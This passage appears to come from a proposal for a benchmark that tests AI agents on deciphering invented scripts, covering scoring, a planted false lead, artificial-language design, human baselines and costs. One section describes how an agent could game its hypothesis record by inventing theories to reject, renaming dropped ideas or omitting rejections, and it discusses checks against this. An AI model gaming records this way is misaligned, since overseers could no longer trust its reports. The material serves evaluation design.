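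The tester also has to show that each readable corpus can be solved by reasoning but not by a shortcut. Lorup uses a difficulty level only if scripted programs meet three conditions on 64 practice puzzles. A program that makes very good use of the evidence must solve at least 75% of them. A plausible program that skips the reasoning may solve at most 25%, and one that relies on a known shortcut may solve at most 35%.

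A program could bypass the investigation by waiting until it has all 3,000 inscriptions and then running a key search with each dictionary. If this succeeds, the corpus tests searching rather than investigation. The tester can then add more sound changes between the lost language and Ilvan, so that the search fails until someone has worked out the grammar. However, a 2019 program already matched two-thirds of the Linear B words that had Greek relatives. There may be no level of difficulty at which the search fails and a careful investigator still succeeds, and then this design wouldn't work.

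### Scoring one run

Imagine that an agent has finished a corpus with the Sorran false lead:

| What the tester measures | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sign values | 60 of 80 correct | 75% |
| Held-out words | 130 of 200 matched with the right drawing | 0.60 after allowing for chance |
| Stated confidence | Four claims, listed below | Brier score of 0.175 |
| Survival of the false lead | Contradicted at hour 72, dropped at hour 90 | 18 hours |
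| Returned ideas | 4 of 25 rejected ideas reopened without new evidence | 16% |

For the held-out words, the tester hides a drawing and asks which of eight kinds of goods it shows. None of these words may occur in the released texts. Otherwise an agent could learn that a group of signs goes with a jar without being able to read the signs. The agent first fixes its sign values and spelling rules, and a fresh agent then applies them with the help of the two dictionaries. Guessing would give 12.5% correct, so the tester rescales a result of 65% to (0.65 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or 0.60.

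The *Brier score* compares stated confidence with the truth. For each claim, the tester takes the probability that the agent gave, subtracts 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false, and squares the difference. The score is the average, and lower is better:

| Claim | Stated probability | Truth | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs 17 and 42 share a consonant | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| Sign 8 is a plain vowel | 0.8 | True | 0.04 |
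| Sign 63 stands for *ku* | 0.6 | True | 0.16 |
| The language is related to Sorran | 0.7 | False | 0.49 |
| **Average** | | | **0.175** |

Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. An agent does best under this rule by reporting its true confidence. If it has a 70% chance of being right, it can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse 0.30 by saying 100%. A real test would need far more than four claims. The tester should choose them, because an agent that picked its own could stick to easy ones, and should repeat the same questions at every release.

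The false lead survives until the agent's probability for Sorran drops below 20%. Some agents will never abandon it, and leaving out their runs would make a model seem faster at abandoning false leads than it is. If three runs take 10, 20 and 30 hours to abandon it and a fourth ends without abandoning it, the average of the first three is 20 hours, but the median of all four is 25. Runs that never adopted the false lead have no survival time, and the tester should report how many there were.

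An agent may have a good reason to reopen an idea, as Oranchak and Blake did when they reran their reading orders with better software. The test should penalize an agent only for reopening an idea without new evidence or a new method. Existing harnesses keep records that could help count these cases. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a harness that marks each line of research as active, validated or pruned.

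The tester shouldn't combine these results into a single score, because it isn't obvious how many correct signs should offset an hour of believing in Sorran.

### Why the answer alone is not enough, and how an agent could game the record

People can reach correct answers without understanding them. In *DISCOVERYWORLD*, Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024) had 11 scientists try simulated research problems. The scientists completed 66% of the tasks on average but found only 55% of the explanations, partly because some tried every possible setting when they got stuck. Everyone completed the hardest task on translating an unknown language, but their explanations scored 68% on average. Jansen and colleagues therefore score the result, the relevant actions and the explanation separately.

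Agents have the same weakness. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs it examined, and that a refutation led them to revise a belief in only 26%. Such an agent might do well on one corpus because its first guess is right, then fail on the next.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a hypothesis record that would suit this test. Each hypothesis has a probability, which the agent can change only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported at 80% or above, as refuted at 20% or below, or as dormant if it can't test the hypothesis further. New entries never overwrite old ones. A comparison agent with the same model and goal but no such record spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief.

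In Takahara and Mizoguchi's runs, no hypothesis that the agent initially gave a probability above 70% was overturned. They point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good ideas, or may have tested those it favoured too gently. A planted false lead could distinguish between these explanations, because the tester would know that a well-supported idea was wrong and when the agent could have discovered this.

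Once the record affects the score, though, an agent has a reason to write it for the grader. It could invent rival theories in order to reject them, bring back a rejected idea under a new name, or never record a rejection so that no idea counts as returned. Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they had agents keep rival explanations and design tests that could refute them. Runs with no intervention in the simulated world fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but the extra testing added little understanding, and the agents made on average only about a quarter of one extra discovery out of a possible eighteen.

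One safeguard is to compare the record with what the agent does. The biochemical study inferred models' beliefs from the experiments they chose, as well as from their written reasoning. In the decipherment test, the harness can log every dictionary search. If an agent gives Sorran a probability of 10% at hour 80 but makes nine-tenths of its searches in the Sorran dictionary until hour 100, it probably gave up the theory closer to hour 100. But an agent might search the Sorran dictionary to confirm that the theory is wrong, so someone would need to read a sample of the logs.

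Reading every record by hand would take too long. Li and colleagues had a language model judge the notes without telling it which agent had written them, and required it to quote the words that supported each verdict. It agreed well with three experts on 51 examples (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). However, it could not assess conclusions that an agent reached but didn't write down. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, which compared AI systems with human contestants on linguistics problems, found that automatic scoring ranked the systems in the same order as a human jury but gave weak ones about 13 points too many. People should therefore check some of the poor runs as well as the best ones.

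The tester also has to decide how much to tell the agent about scoring. Lorup states the whole scoring rule at every step, so that no agent fails by misunderstanding the task. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) withholds the scorecard in some *DISCOVERYWORLD* tasks, where an agent has to accept, revise or reject a hypothesis. A compromise seems best. The tester can explain how it scores sign values, held-out words and probabilities, since an agent does best on those by being right and honest. The tester can also ask for a record without mentioning the count of returned ideas, and nobody should train an agent to improve that count.

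Keeping a record may keep an agent on a false lead for longer. In the simulated medical cases of *Ask WhAI* (2025), early notes in a patient's file influenced later reasoning even after contrary evidence arrived, and hiding those notes weakened the effect. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that failed once to combine two gems in a game, declared "never combine tier-3 gems", and then repeated the same plan without further tests. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) had agents record their findings and what would refute them, and concluded that such records help to retain findings but can't make up for overlooked evidence. Paired runs with and without a compulsory record would show whether keeping one helps on this task.

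### Too regular, or too easy to guess

Hopkins (2022), in *Towards More Natural Artificial Languages*, warns that experiments with artificial languages may lead to wrong conclusions if the languages are too unlike natural ones. Real languages have irregular verbs and rare words, and real scribes make mistakes. If the invented inscriptions had none of these, an agent could succeed by assuming that patterns have no exceptions.

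A tester can add much of this disorder. Sound changes that affect only some forms of a word will produce irregular grammar, and scribes from different towns can have different spelling habits. Word frequencies should also be realistic. Hopkins generated sentences with a method that tends to reuse earlier choices, so a few become very common and many stay rare. These sentences matched the statistics of natural texts better than sentences generated by the usual method.

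Altering a real language, as Bafna and colleagues did, would keep more of the richness of natural text. But *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026) points out that a grammar written from scratch gives the researcher better control. Control matters more for this test because the tester has to know exactly when the evidence starts to count against Sorran. However, a score on invented inscriptions wouldn't show how the same agent would do on Linear A.

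An agent might also learn patterns in how the program generates languages, which is a real danger if a language model chooses the grammar. Alper and colleagues measured diversity as the average share of 16 basic grammatical features on which two languages differ. Natural languages scored 0.43. Languages that Gemini 2.5 Pro invented from a single prompt scored 0.26, so they were more alike than natural languages. Diversity rose to 0.58 when the model listed options for each feature, a random number generator chose among them, and the model built the language in stages.

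Choosing features at random also has a drawback, because features of real languages tend to go together. For example, languages that put the verb last usually put words like "in" and "from" after the noun. A decipherer can reasonably rely on such tendencies, but they don't help when features are chosen at random. Rare combinations may also put models at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to investigation, since Taguchi and Sproat found that models apply common grammatical patterns more accurately than rare ones. The tester could still draw features at random but make common combinations more likely.

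The false lead would be the easiest pattern to guess. After a few corpora, or after reading about the test, an agent might learn to distrust whichever language looks right at first. The tester can prevent this by making the early theory correct in half of the readable corpora, so that an agent that drops it automatically will lose as often as it gains. The tester can also ask every agent to guess the grammar before it sees any inscriptions. If the guesses are reliably better than chance, the generator has become predictable. Lorup keeps the key that generates its final puzzles private and checks that submitting the answer to one puzzle doesn't solve another, and both precautions would work here.

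### People, money and sample size

Human results would help show whether a low score means that an agent is weak or that the corpus is unreasonable. *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people and found that the models of the time grasped an invented language's grammar less systematically. But a long decipherment would take people far more time than a set of grammar exercises. If one corpus took a person 200 hours, testing ten people on one corpus each would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. Even checking the languages is slow. Two doctoral students in linguistics spent about 35 hours checking 20 of Alper and colleagues' short language descriptions and 200 sentences.

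A more practical option would be to give a few people the first two releases and compare their results with an agent's at the same point. That would measure the early analysis, but not how people respond when the inland texts arrive. A separate group could start at hour 72 with an agent's notes and the Sorran theory already in place. This comparison would be weaker, because people give up someone else's theory more easily than their own.

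Agents are cheaper, but still expensive. At the $3,000 per agent that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, one run on each of the 25 corpora would cost $75,000 per model, and a second condition would double that. Jansen and colleagues used only five versions of each task because of cost, although their simulated world is inexpensive to run. A smaller budget saves money but changes what the test measures, because a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens for reasoning. On Lorup's harder puzzles, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 with its default effort and a limit of 16,384 tokens per call, and 57 with its maximum effort and a limit of 393,216.

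With only 20 readable corpora, the test would measure an agent's success rate imprecisely. If the agent reads 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing that to between 40% and 60% would require 93 corpora and cost $279,000. The interval is wider for the false lead, which is misleading in only ten of the corpora. If an agent drops it in time in five of those, the interval runs from 24% to 76%. Scoring individual signs doesn't solve this problem. Twenty corpora contain 1,600 signs, but one wrong value in a grid can spoil a whole row, so the signs amount to far fewer than 1,600 independent observations.

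Comparing two agents on the same corpora is more efficient, because the difficulty of each corpus affects both. Only the corpora that one agent deciphers and the other doesn't provide evidence of a difference between them. If the first agent alone deciphers six corpora and the second alone deciphers one, equally good agents would still produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. At eight to one, the probability is about 4%. A test of this size could therefore reveal a large difference between two agents, but it would probably miss a modest improvement in how one of them keeps notes.
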